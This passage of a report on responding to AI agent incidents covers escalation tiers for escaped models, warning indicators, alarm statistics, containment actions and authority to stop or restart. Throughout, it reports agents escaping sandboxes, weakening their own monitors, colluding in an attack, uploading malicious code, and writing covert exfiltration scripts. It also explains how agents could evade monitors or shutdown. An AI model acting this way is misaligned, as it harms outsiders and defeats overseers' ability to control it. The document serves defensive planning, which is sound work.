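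The Moltbook database also scored only 2 or 3 for actual harm, though it could have reached 4 or 5 if somebody had exploited the weakness. It still triggered an alert because it met the criterion for near misses.

Two of the discarded incidents would worry a company planner. In the ricin case, nobody had confirmed that AI was involved, and the first question in the sequence is whether AI was a cause. A cloud company's report of a suspicious account would also be unconfirmed at first, so a developer's plan should hold such reports in a low tier, with a deadline for checking them. In the school-shooting case, OpenAI's systems had flagged the user's conversations, and the criteria discarded the incident because AI was a possible means of detection, not a cause.

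The test is limited evidence because the people who wrote the criteria also applied them. They acknowledge that other assessors might have judged some cases differently, and they have not shown that two people would apply the criteria alike. None of the ten incidents involved a model running outside its developer's control. The criterion that matters most here requires immediate escalation if a model helps with mass-casualty weapons, its weights are stolen or its developer loses control of it, whether or not harm has followed. Gomez and colleagues report that the espionage campaign triggered immediate escalation, although it does not obviously meet any of those three conditions.

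The paper's explanation of why existing rules miss incidents is more useful to a planner than the score. It lists four faults in those rules, three of which apply directly to an escaped model.

A trigger that requires confirmed harm, as California's law does for model weights, may never fire. The developer may be the only organisation that knows its weights were stolen, yet never see what the thief does with them. Gomez and colleagues propose acting before harm occurs when the time to intervene is short, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the risk and the result. An escaped frontier model clearly meets the first and third conditions, but the likelihood of severe harm is debatable.

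Judging incidents one at a time is also a mistake. European financial rules require firms to combine incidents that have the same root cause. OpenAI could have done this in 2026. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, OpenAI disclosed that earlier models had run into the same sandbox obstacle and given up. *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI's teams saw signs of agents breaking out of test environments as early as May. If every third near miss from the same weakness had been moved up a tier, someone might have had to deal with the weakness before July.

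The last of the three is a threshold that nobody has the data to test. Gomez and colleagues describe triggers as depending on definitions, and definitions as depending on data. A developer cannot use "the model has escaped" as a trigger if it keeps no record of where copies of the model's weights are supposed to be.

The fourth fault they identify concerns harm with no clear beginning, such as the gradual effects of chatbots on users. They suggest watching for an abnormal change in the rate of such harm, as banks do with fraud losses. An escape is usually a discrete event, but the same method could work for the minor violations that agents commit all the time. Homeland Security Newswire's *The 'War Games' Problem* (2026) cites an Axios report that AI companies are investigating tens of thousands of incidents involving their agents. That is too many to hold a meeting about each one, so a company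 could watch for a jump in the weekly number, such as a doubling.

### Seven warning indicators

Intelligence agencies developed "indications and warning" during the Cold War to anticipate attacks. Analysts list what an enemy would probably do before attacking, such as moving troops or equipment, and then watch for it. An indicator is an item on that list, and an indication is evidence that it is happening. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues apply the method to AI with seven indicators. The signs they describe make it possible to sort the indicators by how easily a monitoring team could observe them, though they do not do this themselves.

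| Indicator | What it means | Signs | Visible in logs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | The system seeks access, money, computing power or human help beyond its limits | Unusual calls to other software, network connections, permission requests or data transfers | Yes |
| Self-preserving behaviour | It avoids shutdown, correction or replacement | A changed shutdown script; hidden errors; a return to old behaviour after a safety update | The act, yes; the reason, no |
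| Model and behaviour drift | Its safe behaviour decays over time, or it changes its own training | Unlogged changes to the model; unexpected retraining; a slow decline in truthfulness | Changes to files, yes; slow decline, only by comparison over time |
| Deception | It creates false beliefs in people | Answers that differ between tests and real use, or between kinds of user | No, needs interpretation |
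| Manipulation | It exploits vulnerable people or weak oversight | Pressure on operators or users; coordination with other AI systems to gain access | Messages, yes; their purpose, no |
| Scheming | It covertly pursues other goals while seeming to comply | Missing or inconsistent reasoning records; invented explanations | No, needs interpretation |
| Goal misgeneralisation | It competently pursues a goal its developers did not intend | Success in training but harmful methods or poor results in new settings | No, needs interpretation |

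Unauthorised resource acquisition is the only indicator that can be read more or less directly from logs. It is also the one closest to external propagation, and the one that all the incidents in IST's August analysis had in common.

One of Anthropic's incidents shows why a model's intent makes a poor trigger. Claude Mythos 5 was working on a hacking exercise and had been told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. It registered an email address, opened an account on a public library of Python software and uploaded a malicious package, which ran on 15 real systems belonging to strangers. The model had written in its reasoning that doing this on the real internet would be an attack and was "not okay", but then concluded that the environment was staged. A reviewer could call that scheming or an honest mistake, and would need time to make the case for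 either. The network log would have shown an upload from a test machine to a public website, which is enough for a trigger.

Interpreting the evidence is also slow. Axios reports that outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack had six days to examine more than 70,000 messages and files and 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning. At a minute each, one person would have needed nearly 1,200 hours to read the messages and files alone. The investigators relied heavily on AI systems to read the material. They did not believe that an agent had deceived them during the work, but they could not confirm it.

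Logs can also mislead if an agent can alter them. The Mitiga executive writing in TechRadar says that agents have weakened their own monitors, and recommends treating an agent's account of itself as only a claim and relying on records kept by the system that received its actions. He also points out that the October 2026 guidance from US agencies names four places to monitor (the model, the software that runs the agent, the host computer and the network) but leaves out accounts and access tokens. This gap matters for external propagation because an agent that rents a server with a stolen login may leave its clearest trace in the login records.

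### Containment has become faster than detection

In December 2026, Verma argued in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that companies had quickly locked systems down after the summer's incidents, but that the ability to detect loss of control, which containment requires, had not kept pace with what the models could do.

The known timings mostly support her. AISI stopped its test runs and isolated the machines within an hour of noticing unusual data transfers on 28 July, according to Eurasia Review. In other incidents, detection alone took much longer than that. Hindustan Times dates the compromise of Hugging Face's systems to 11–13 July and OpenAI's detection of suspicious internal activity to 19 July. TechRadar reports that a false tip which an Anthropic model sent to Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. These few disclosed cases probably make detection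 look faster than it is, because a company may never disclose an incident that it never notices.

The deadlines in each trigger should run from when the evidence is first logged, not from when somebody reads it. Otherwise, a company could respond two months after the evidence was logged and still meet every deadline in its plan.

### How often an alarm is right

More sensitive alarms speed up detection, but they are often false. All figures in the following example are invented.

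An alarm watches agent runs for signs that an agent is copying weights out. It catches 90% of real cases and fires by mistake on 1% of harmless runs. Real cases occur once in 1,000 runs. In 100,000 runs, there are then 100 real cases, of which the alarm catches 90. There are also 99,900 harmless runs, and it fires on 999 of them. The chance that any given alarm is real is

90 ÷ (90 + 999) ≈ 8%.

An alarm that sounds excellent is wrong eleven times out of twelve, because harmless runs are so much more common than dangerous ones.

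It doesn't follow that responders should ignore it. Suppose an action costs C and would avert a loss of L if the alarm is real. If p is the chance that it is real, the action averts p × L on average, so it is worthwhile when

p > C ÷ L.

If a model's spread would cause a $500 million loss, a pause that costs $2 million is worthwhile when the probability of spread is above 0.4%. An alarm that indicates an 8% probability therefore justifies an immediate pause. A shutdown that costs $100 million is worthwhile only above 20%, so it has to wait for confirmation.

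The second check does not have to be very accurate. Suppose it recognises 80% of the real cases and wrongly confirms 10% of the false alarms. Then 72 real alarms and about 100 false ones pass both checks, and the chance that a confirmed alarm is real rises to 42%, comfortably enough to justify the shutdown. But the second check must make different mistakes from the first. If both run on the same transcripts and misclassify the same innocent behaviour, the second might confirm half the false alarms. The chance would then be only about 13%, too low to justify the shutdown.

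The base rate affects the calculation most, and real figures vary enormously. Anthropic's review found six affected runs among 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, about 1 in 12, but it had deliberately allowed internet access and the developers' cyber safeguards had been switched off. The invented alarm would be right 0.4% of the time at Anthropic's rate and 89% of the time at AISI's. At Anthropic's rate, even the $2 million pause narrowly fails the test. Neither organisation was counting copies outside the developer's control, and nobody has a base rate for those. A developer can still make its alarms more likely to be right by using the most sensitive ones where an escape is most feasible, for example on agents that can both read weights and reach the internet.

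The formula has some traps for a company that applies it mechanically.

Only the loss that the action would prevent counts. Switching off the developer's own servers does little to stop a copy running on somebody else's. If the $100 million shutdown would avert only half the loss, the loss must be at least 40% likely, instead of 20%, to justify it.

The plan should also state that losses to outsiders count in full. If the company expected to bear only $20 million of the $500 million loss and counted only that share, the $2 million pause would be justified only if the loss were at least 10% likely, and the 8% alarm would fall short. Skipping the pause would then be rational for the company's shareholders, even though it would be bad for everyone else.

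Finally, the formula treats each alarm separately, but the people on duty have to respond to all 1,089. They would soon mute an alarm that halted the company's work every time. Stix and colleagues worry about a similar problem in public, where people raise the alarm over minor events and others come to doubt the whole subject. A company can address this by making its first action narrower. If suspending one run costs $5,000, it is worthwhile at a chance of 1 in 100,000, so almost any alarm would justify it. At the other extreme, Gruetzemacher wants very high confidence before anyone shuts down critical infrastructure, and he generally opposes automatic triggers because of the harm a false positive would do.

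### A sample set of tiers

The following four tiers are illustrative. No company or government has adopted them, and the time limits and counts are invented. Any one trigger is enough to activate its tier, and none requires proof of harm, cause or intent. Higher tiers require stronger evidence because their actions are more disruptive.

| Tier | Triggers | Evidence that settles it | Moves up a tier when |
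|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Near miss | A test environment had an unapproved route to the outside, but no agent used it; an agent wrote code to copy weights out but did not run it | Configuration records, the agent's transcript, and a network log showing no outside connection | The same weakness causes a third near miss within 30 days |
| 2. Breakout or suspected copy | An agent connected to an outside system without permission; a large unexplained transfer left a machine that stores weights; an outsider reports a copy | Network and storage logs that the agent cannot edit; the outsider's written report | Nobody has ruled out a copy within four hours |
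| 3. One confirmed copy outside | The model is running on one host that the developer does not control | The host's files match the weights, or the copy's answers to secret test questions match the model's | A second host appears, or nobody has isolated the first within two hours |
| 4. Confirmed copies on several outside hosts | Copies are running on two or more outside hosts; a copy reappears after somebody removed it | The same match, on each host or after the removal | No higher tier; responders review the scale of the response every few hours |

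The time limits in the last column determine what happens when the facts are still uncertain. Engineers can agree that four hours have passed even if they disagree about whether a transfer contained weights. This rule will sometimes put a false alarm in Tier 3. A developer that can't tolerate this should develop a faster check rather than extend the time limit, which would give a real copy more time to move.

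In November 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them, according to Hindustan Times. If the scripts had been for copying weights, the case would belong in Tier 1.

The attack on Hugging Face would have started in Tier 2, and could have stayed there if OpenAI had established within four hours that no weights had left. That tier may seem low for a break-in that lasted days, because the tiers measure only how far a model has spread. A developer would also need a second scale for harm to outsiders, and should respond at the higher of the two tiers.

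## Choosing containment actions and the conditions for restarting

A severity tier is useful only if the plan attaches actions to it. Suppose an agent has connected to an outside machine without permission, which the sample scheme places in Tier 2. The engineer on duty could end that one run, switch off every model the company operates, or do something in between. She will choose better if someone has already worked out what each action would stop and what it would disrupt. Saul (2026), who runs the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services (AWS), recommends preparing a decision tree that shows what responders can isolate without breaking live services and the consequences of doing nothing. Planners can easily forget those consequences, and waiting will seem harmless if the plan lists only the damage that acting would do.

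NIST's older incident handbook had a longer list of considerations, which an AWS guide reproduces. It covers the possible damage, the need for evidence, the effect on services, the time and resources the action needs, whether it contains the problem fully or partly, and how long it will last. Its examples of duration are an emergency workaround to remove in four hours, a temporary one to remove in two weeks, and a permanent solution. An expiry time makes somebody decide whether to keep the measure. It should never lift the measure automatically, because a missed deadline could then reconnect an agent before anyone has finished investigating it.

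### What has to be in place beforehand

The October 2026 key practices from NIST, NSA and CISA are the closest thing to an official US standard for these choices. The agencies group the ten practices into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, so most of the advice concerns systems the developer still controls.

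The actions available to responders depend largely on what the developer has prepared. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend giving agents only the access their task needs and sending any network traffic through a monitored gateway, if possible to a fixed list of approved addresses. Where they can, developers should set up separate computers for each task and discard them afterwards, so that responders can stop one without interrupting anyone else's work. The agencies also recommend a written policy that specifies the response to defined scenarios, software that enforces the policy automatically, and a fast way to block or terminate agents. MeriTalk reports that participants in NIST's May workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react, which is why automation matters.

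To monitor agents, the agencies suggest planting "canaries", decoys such as a fake password that no legitimate task would use. An agent that touches one has probably left its permitted area. According to National Law Review, the agencies also advise developers to assume that an agent's output may contain an attack on the monitor that reads it. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports a further caution against relying only on AI systems to monitor and restrain agents. Companies do almost exactly that, and METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that it had become industry practice because of the volume of data involved.

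### Six actions, from narrow to wide

The table lists six actions a developer can take on its own systems. The entries are general judgements, and a real plan would replace them with times and costs the developer has measured.

| Action | What it stops | Main cost | Reversing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| End the affected runs | The agents that set off the alarm | Unfinished work | Easy: start the task again |
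| Pause similar agents | Other agents likely to do the same | Idle computers, delayed work | Easy, if the pause saves each agent's state |
| Revoke credentials | Use of accounts and services from any machine | Other programs with the same credentials stop working | Issue new ones, which is slow without an inventory |
| Close network access | Outgoing data and commands | All work that needs the connection | Quick |
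| Halt a training run or a service | Further changes to the model, or customers' use of it | Idle chips, lost progress, interrupted customers | Hours or days |
| Full shutdown | Every model on the developer's systems | All of the above, and disruption to services that depend on the models | Slow, in stages |

The agencies recommend that software end affected runs automatically. This can fail if the software only tells the agent to stop. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* points out that this instruction does little while the agent can still use its tools. Responders have to stop the harness, the software that carries out the agent's actions. Another program may also restart the agent. CrowdStrike, a security company, sells a "kill switch" that terminates an agent, blocks it from relaunching and cuts its network access, according to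 Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*. A plan that only terminates the agent is incomplete. Even a successful shutdown can do harm if it interrupts the agent while it is moving a customer's data.

Pausing similar agents helps because the alarm may have caught only some of those involved. About 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. If a monitor had flagged 40 of the attackers and responders had ended only those runs, 94% of the attackers would have carried on. The agencies recommend investigating similar agents both for involvement and for the same failure of controls, but a plan has to define "similar" before anyone can pause them. A reasonable definition would include every agent with the same model, access or communication channel as a flagged agent. Pausing can still fail later if the paused agents resume and read messages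 that agents left for one another.

Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that let a program use an account. Ariel Parnes, an executive at Mitiga, writes in TechRadar that stopping a process is not enough if its tokens stay valid, because the access remains. According to ExecutiveGov, participants in NIST's workshop similarly called for "authorization-scoped containment", which means limiting what an agent may do across all connected services as well as isolating the machine it runs on.

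Revoking one agent's credentials causes little disruption to other programs if every agent has its own. If forty programs share one key, revoking it stops all forty, so an engineer may hesitate to do it. Revocation also works only on credentials the developer knows about and controls. Changing Anthropic's own passwords would not have closed the outside accounts that Claude Mythos 5 opened.

Closing network access is the most valuable single action against a breakout, because the agents affect outside systems only by sending them instructions. It also interrupts any ongoing transfer of weights. It takes one step if the network has a single gateway, but responders may miss an exit if there are many. Closing access doesn't remove anything an agent has already placed outside, such as the package that Mythos 5 uploaded. Responders may also need the network to communicate, so the plan should give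 them another way to talk. CISA's list of common mistakes in ordinary cyber incidents, which TechTarget summarises, includes communicating over the network where the incident happened.

Halting a training run costs more. At $2 an hour, the upper rental price that Air and colleagues gave for a data-centre chip, 10,000 idle chips cost $480,000 a day. The $2 million pause in the alarm example would therefore last about four days with 10,000 chips, or ten hours with 100,000. Developers save checkpoints (copies of the partly trained weights) at intervals, so a halt loses only the work done since the last checkpoint. Halting the run does not stop agents already running on an earlier checkpoint.

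A company can sometimes avoid halting a whole service. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), an industry guide, lists milder options, such as disabling the model's tools, requiring a person to approve its actions, or returning customers to an earlier model. The last option helps only if the earlier model lacks the fault, which somebody should check before an emergency.

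Full shutdown avoids the need to work out which agents misbehaved. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* describes the usual objections, including disruption to critical services and the possibility that an agent capable of escaping could also disable the switch. A developer whose monitors and investigators depend on its own models would also lose its main means of reading the logs. The agencies recommend that investigators check key facts with people and with models from outside the family involved in the incident. A developer that has arranged access to such a model in advance can shut down its own models and still investigate.

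### How wide the first action should be

Under the sample tiers, ending the run and closing the unapproved route would be enough for most Tier 1 cases. In Tier 2, the developer should normally pause similar agents, revoke their credentials and close their network access at the same time, since it does not yet know whether a copy has left. From Tier 3 upward, it should also halt everything that can read the weights to prevent more copies from leaving, though none of these measures stops copies that are already outside.

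ETN's *Tekoälyagentin tappokytkin on vasta viimeinen keino* reports that Check Point, another security company, argues that a kill switch should be a last resort. The company thinks software should stop an agent immediately if an attacker has hijacked it. More often, in its view, an agent is only pursuing its task too single-mindedly, in which case software can block the dangerous step and offer a safe alternative. In Check Point's experiments, this approach prevented attacks about as well as blocking alone, and agents completed nearly as many tasks as they did without any security mechanism. The company also warns that people work around controls that interrupt them too often.

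That is a good argument for everyday deployment, though it comes from a seller of such tools and from a research setting. It is weaker for an agent that may be copying weights, because steering works only if every action passes through the developer's software, and a suspected escape puts that in doubt.

Many organisations that use agents have not automated even the narrowest containment action, blocking a single agent. In a January Cloud Security Alliance survey of 418 IT and security professionals, 11% said they automatically block an agent that acts outside its job, according to PYMNTS's *CrowdStrike Lets Security Teams Kill Rogue AI Agents*. Another 38% wait for a person to approve the action, and 24% only log it. Developers of frontier models may do better, but the survey did not cover them as a group.

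The agencies want shutdown policies to cover control failures and monitor outages or tampering as well as misbehaviour, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. A developer that followed this advice would stop its agents when a monitor failed, even if no agent had done anything wrong. These stoppages may be expensive, but the policy gives the company a strong reason to keep its monitors working and removes the advantage an agent could gain by disabling one.

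### Stopping an agent without losing the evidence

Ending a run can destroy the best record of what happened, including the agent's working text, its temporary files and the state of its machine. This is more likely on single-use infrastructure. But waiting to collect everything first gives the agent more time to do damage or alter the record.

Guidance on ordinary intrusions generally warns against acting too soon. CISA lists blocking an attacker's infrastructure or resetting credentials too early as mistakes. The usual reason is that a human intruder who notices one blocked route can switch to another before the defenders have found the rest. This advice applies less strongly to agents on the developer's own servers, which the developer can freeze all at once. But if responders stop only a few agents in a group that communicates, the others may react by switching to routes the responders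 haven't found.

The key practices include preserving evidence as far as an investigation needs it. National Law Review lists the model's weights and intermediate checkpoints, the environment the agent worked in, the sandbox and network logs, and rejected actions, which show what the agent tried before it found something that worked. The logs should be timestamped, tamper-resistant and complete enough to reconstruct the agent's steps, tool use and written reasoning. Saving the weights is especially urgent for a model in training, because training keeps changing them and the version that misbehaved may soon no longer exist.

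A plan can resolve most of the conflict by fixing the order of the steps. Responders first freeze the agents and close their network access, then copy the machines' contents, and end the runs last. The order matters even when copying is quick. Copying a terabyte of working memory at 2 gigabytes a second takes a little over eight minutes. An agent still running during that time could send out about 62 gigabytes over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection, more than twice the size of the 27-gigabyte model in the table of transfer times.

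The plan also needs a rule for when the freeze fails. If the agent can reach the weights or an outside system, responders should prioritize stopping it, even if that means losing the evidence. They can wait for the copy if the agent is in a sandbox with no outside connection. If the developer has been sending logs to a separate system all along, a sudden stop loses only the last few moments of logs.

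Organisations also have to keep evidence until somebody asks for it. Parnes notes that many organisations delete logs after 90 days, while Google took roughly four months to confirm that Gemini had breached three companies in May. CISA recommends keeping logs for at least a year. But logs may contain customers' private data, and workshop participants recognised a tension between preserving the logs and protecting that data. National Law Review advises companies to reconcile the evidence rules with their privacy and deletion policies before an incident. Saving weights is also risky because each preserved checkpoint is another copy that somebody could steal.

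### Incidents during training

Misbehaviour during training can change the model, whereas misbehaviour in a test does not. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, software scores the model's attempts at a task and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If an agent gets a high score by leaving its sandbox and finding the answer outside, training rewards it for leaving. Restarting from the latest checkpoint would then bring back a model that is slightly more inclined to leave again.

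The agencies therefore recommend "training-safe recovery". According to National Law Review, this means recovering without reinforcing the behaviour that led to the incident or making later misbehaviour harder to detect.

For the first aim, a developer can remove the affected runs from the training data, repair the scoring and return to a checkpoint from before the behaviour began. Slow detection makes the last step expensive. Going back a week on the imaginary 10,000-chip run discards about $3.4 million of computing. The team may also struggle to tell which checkpoint predates the behaviour. Warning signs appeared at OpenAI two months before the attack on Hugging Face, which suggests that a tendency can begin well before the first serious incident.

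The second aim rules out punishing the model whenever a monitor catches it. Suppose agents leave their sandbox in 1,000 training runs and the monitor catches 900 of them. Training penalises those 900 and rewards the other 100, which scored well without being caught. This discourages leaving, but it also reinforces whatever made the 100 hard to notice. The developer might then see fewer alarms without being able to tell whether the behaviour had stopped or had become harder to detect.

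The Coalition for Secure AI suggests using material from incidents in later rounds of training. That may be sensible for a chatbot that gives offensive answers. But if an agent has evaded its controls, the developer should keep at least one monitor whose results are never used in training, so that the developer still has an independent check.

### Conditions for restarting

Pressure to restart builds quickly, because the company sees the cost of idle chips every day but not the risk of a second incident. Written conditions for restarting help only if the company agrees on them before that pressure begins. National Law Review's account of the seventh key practice contains four conditions that a plan can adopt almost unchanged.

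The first condition for restarting is that engineers rebuild from verified baselines, meaning versions of the weights, harness code, machine images and tool settings that they have confirmed to be sound. Cleaning the existing system is faster, but it only works if engineers find everything the agent left behind, such as a hidden way back in or a channel for messages to other agents. Rebuilding replaces what a search would miss, as long as the baseline dates from before the agent could alter it. Engineers must also patch or report the weaknesses the agent used. CISA lists fixing the affected system but leaving the root cause in place as a mistake, so if engineers can't explain the incident, they have reason to restart with less access than before.

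Next, the team tests the controls, including the monitors, the logs, the list of approved addresses, the permission limits and the shutdown mechanism. A control can appear in the configuration and still fail, so the team should try to reach a forbidden address and see whether the gateway blocks it. For the shutdown mechanism, Homeland Security Newswire describes a "stand-down drill", in which testers order an agent to stop and then check that it has lost access to every system and is doing nothing. Testers need to run the drill on groups of agents working together, because tests of single agents can miss what a group can do.

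The developer must also show that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident. The agencies suggest replaying it. Engineers can feed the recorded actions through the new controls and see whether an alarm sounds or the gateway blocks them. This is a fair test of those exact actions but weaker evidence about the next incident, because an agent may take a different route when it meets the same obstacle. Testers should therefore vary the recording, for example by changing the order of the steps or the tool the agent uses.

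A developer might instead put the model back in the same situation many times and count the escapes, but that takes far more runs than most people would guess. If an agent escapes in a fraction p of runs, the chance of seeing no escape in N runs is

(1 − p)^N,

which falls to about 5% when N = 3 ÷ p. Anthropic's review found about one affected run in 23,500. To be 95% confident that the true rate was below that, the developer would need about 70,500 runs without an escape, half as many as the entire review covered. Twenty clean runs would show only that the rate was probably below 14%. A modest number of repeat runs can reveal that a fix has failed, but it cannot show that a rare behaviour has gone.

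The last condition for restarting is a written decision that records the remaining risk. Under the key practices, senior leadership must be satisfied with the level of risk before runs resume. Johnson reports that leaders should decide only after hearing about the relevant risks. The record should name the person who accepted the risk and state what the company still does not know, such as how the agents found the weakness, to show that the person made an informed decision.

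"Satisfied" is a weak standard because the people who must be satisfied are also responsible for the company's revenue. The agencies separately recommend that independent auditors assess a developer's controls and monitoring. A developer could strengthen the restart decision by asking those auditors to confirm the first three conditions before anyone signs the fourth.

If the model has spread outside the developer's systems, restarting requires a further condition, which follows from the key practices' focus on the developer's own systems. Before restarting any system that can read the weights, the developer should know how the known copies got out and have closed that route. It need not wait until every outside copy is gone, which could take months or prove impossible. Remaining copies are a reason to continue the response, but they do not make a repaired training run more dangerous.

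### The organisations that agents harm

Parnes complains more broadly in TechRadar that the agencies wrote for developers and left the victims to look after themselves. He counts roughly 30 incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October, and says the total is probably above 80. About half reached an outside party. None of the affected organisations he lists was training or testing an agent at the time.

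Parnes's best example is that Practice 6.4 covers only the credentials "under the organization's control", so if an agent obtained a token for a victim's cloud account, the victim has to cancel it. The victim must also search for anything the agent left, such as new accounts or connections to other software. When a supplier announces a fix for its agent, he advises customers to replay the incident against their own monitors before switching the agent back on.

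Several of his ten recommendations would create work for a security company like his, but he credits the document as the first joint government attempt of its kind. His criticism fairly describes a gap, but it is less fair to fault the document for it, because its stated purpose is to guide the organisations that train and test agents. The agencies recommend that developers open a channel for reports from outsiders and notify the parties their agents affect. Neither recommendation covers how a victim should contain the damage on its own network.

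CISA has since addressed part of that gap. In December it issued guidance for defenders after intrusions at government bodies and critical infrastructure, calling for faster containment, tighter access controls and advance authorization (Eddy, 2026, *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*). If managers approve certain actions beforehand, the person on duty can take them at night without first having to reach a manager.

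### What NIST plans next

NIST published its report on the May workshop, Internal Report 8621, on 2 November 2026. The report states that response cycles built for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when organisations apply them to AI. This claim is stronger than anything in the key practices, which mostly extend established methods.

Besides possibly revising SP 800-61 in two parts, NIST plans to examine how organisations should keep logs for AI incidents, which could lead to changes in its log-management handbook, SP 800-92. It also intends to set up a community of interest to run exercises and share lessons, and to convene a group of developers and testers on monitoring and containing agents. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the notice announcing the report, also lists possible new resources for model developers and work on how developers, deployers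 and users should divide responsibility.

A method for withdrawing an agent's permissions across many companies' services at once would be the most useful result for containment. Participants identified the need but did not decide how to meet it, and MeriTalk reports that the road map has no deadlines. The key practices also leave severity scores for control incidents to future work, so for now each developer has to decide how serious an incident must be to justify each action.

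## Deciding who inside a company may order containment

An engineer who has found the right action in the plan still needs permission to take it. If closing the network takes her ten seconds but finding someone to approve it takes an hour, the company takes an hour to respond. At 1 gigabit a second, that is long enough for 43% of the imaginary frontier model's weights to leave the network.

A plan therefore has to specify who may order each containment action. Developers' published frameworks offer little guidance. Somani and colleagues found that the frameworks had no consistent approach to escalating a risk and no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response.

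### Software, an engineer, a lead, the chief executive or the board

The times in this table are rough guesses for a large company at night.

| Who decides | Time to act | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Seconds | Works at any hour | Acts on false alarms and misses unfamiliar cases |
| On-call engineer | Minutes | Can read the logs first | May hesitate over an expensive action |
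| Security or safety lead | Up to an hour | Knows both the systems and the risks | May be asleep or on a plane |
| Chief executive | An hour or more | Can commit the whole company | Relies on other people's accounts, and feels the commercial pressure most |
| Board | Hours or days | Can overrule the chief executive | Too slow for a first response |

Automatic shutdown still depends on a human decision, because someone has to choose the threshold that triggers it. The plan should name that person, who is accountable for needless shutdowns as well as missed escapes. It should also treat disabling an automatic shutdown, or making it less sensitive, as a serious decision. Otherwise a product team tired of weekly interruptions could remove the company's fastest protection without anyone senior noticing.

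For everyone else, the choice is between acting now and waiting for somebody with better judgement. The invented alarm from the discussion of triggers shows how to compare the two. The alarm has an 8% chance of being real, a pause costs $2 million, and a real escape would cause a $500 million loss. Suppose that reaching a senior manager takes an hour, and that she always recognises a false alarm. Waiting for her avoids a needless pause 92% of the time, which saves $1.84 million on average. But if the alarm is real, the hour's delay lets through some share d of the loss, at an average cost of

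0.08 × d × $500 million = d × $40 million.

Waiting is worthwhile only if d is below 4.6%. An hour is several times longer than a small model needs to leave, so the engineer should pause the agents without asking for approval.

The answer is different for the $100 million shutdown. Once the second check has raised the chance of a real escape to 42%, waiting an hour saves $58 million on average and costs d × $210 million, so it is worthwhile if less than about 28% of the loss occurs during that hour. The share is probably below 28% if the engineer has already closed the network. She can therefore take the cheap actions alone and leave the expensive one to somebody senior, who will have an hour to think because the cheap actions have slowed the model's spread.

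Commercial pressure complicates this, because the people with the broadest view of the company also feel most responsible for its revenue. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the largest AI companies have weakened key safety commitments as their models have become more powerful. It covers the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades companies' safety practices. The index's reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost". This evidence concerns written policies, and nobody has published a comparable record of emergency decisions. Still, an executive who has relaxed a safety rule after months of discussion may also be slow to halt a product in an emergency.

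Engineers feel the pressure too. Someone who stops a large training run on a false alarm has to face the colleagues whose work she interrupted, and she may worry about her job. If the company gives her the authority but punishes her for the first mistake, the next engineer will call a manager instead of stopping the run.

### Stopping quickly and restarting slowly

Advance delegation deals with both problems. Senior management decides beforehand which systems the staff on duty may stop and under what conditions, so the staff don't need to ask permission during an incident. Only named senior people can approve a restart, after the checks described in the previous section.

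Stopping a model and restarting it need different rules because a needless stop causes some idle time and can be corrected in the morning, while a mistaken restart could let more copies out, which may be impossible to reverse. Suppose a company has three senior people with authority over its models. Each has a 70% chance of answering within fifteen minutes at night and, under pressure, a 20% chance of approving an unsafe restart.

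| Whose approval the plan requires | Chance of a stop order within fifteen minutes | Chance of approving an unsafe restart |
|---|---|---|
| One named person | 70% | 20% |
| Any one of the three | 97% | 49% |
| Any two of the three | 78% | 10% |
| All three | 34% | 1% |

Letting any one of the three decide alone is the best rule for stopping and the worst for restarting. A company that used a majority vote for both decisions would fail to stop in time on about one night in five and would approve one unsafe restart in ten.

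These figures assume the three people are independent, but in practice they aren't. They may all be at the same company event when the alarm sounds. They also hear the same arguments for resuming work, often from the same chief executive, so the true chance of a mistaken restart is higher than 1%. Adding a fourth executive would help less than adding someone whose pay doesn't depend on the product, such as an outside auditor.

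Letting any one of the three people order a stop also produces more needless stops. If each would wrongly order a stop on 5% of false alarms, independently of the others, at least one would do so on about 14%. That rate is tolerable for a pause of a few hours, but it is one reason to limit how many people can order a full shutdown.

A company that delegates this authority can easily overlook some practical requirements. The engineer's account must have the technical permissions to do what the plan allows, and somebody should check them regularly because permissions change. The plan should protect anyone who stops a system in good faith, even if the alarm turns out to be false. It should also define cancelling a stop order as a restart. Otherwise, a vice-president could call the engineer ten minutes later, order everything switched back on, and claim that no restart had taken place.

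The company must also be able to verify who is giving the order. An agent that can write emails could send a message in the chief executive's name saying that the incident is over. Staff should accept a restart order only through a channel that the agents cannot reach, such as a phone call that staff make to a number they already have. A stop order needs less checking because a forged one does less harm.

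Unclear ownership of an agent also delays containment. In June 2026, Google DeepMind set out a plan to protect itself from its own internal agents. Fortune (2026) reported the company's concern that automated workflows can make it unclear whom an agent is working for. One agent may do tasks that belong to several roles. The company proposed permissions that change in real time with the task. These may limit what an agent can do at any moment, but they make it harder to find the manager responsible for the agent. The engineer on duty should therefore be able to stop any agent in the company, whichever team started it.

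### Authority to release is not authority to contain

Companies have given much more thought to who may release a model than to who may stop one. Giving both decisions to the same committee would be a mistake, even though its members already know the model's risks. The main reason is that when the committee fails to decide, a release is merely delayed, but a model that has escaped keeps spreading.

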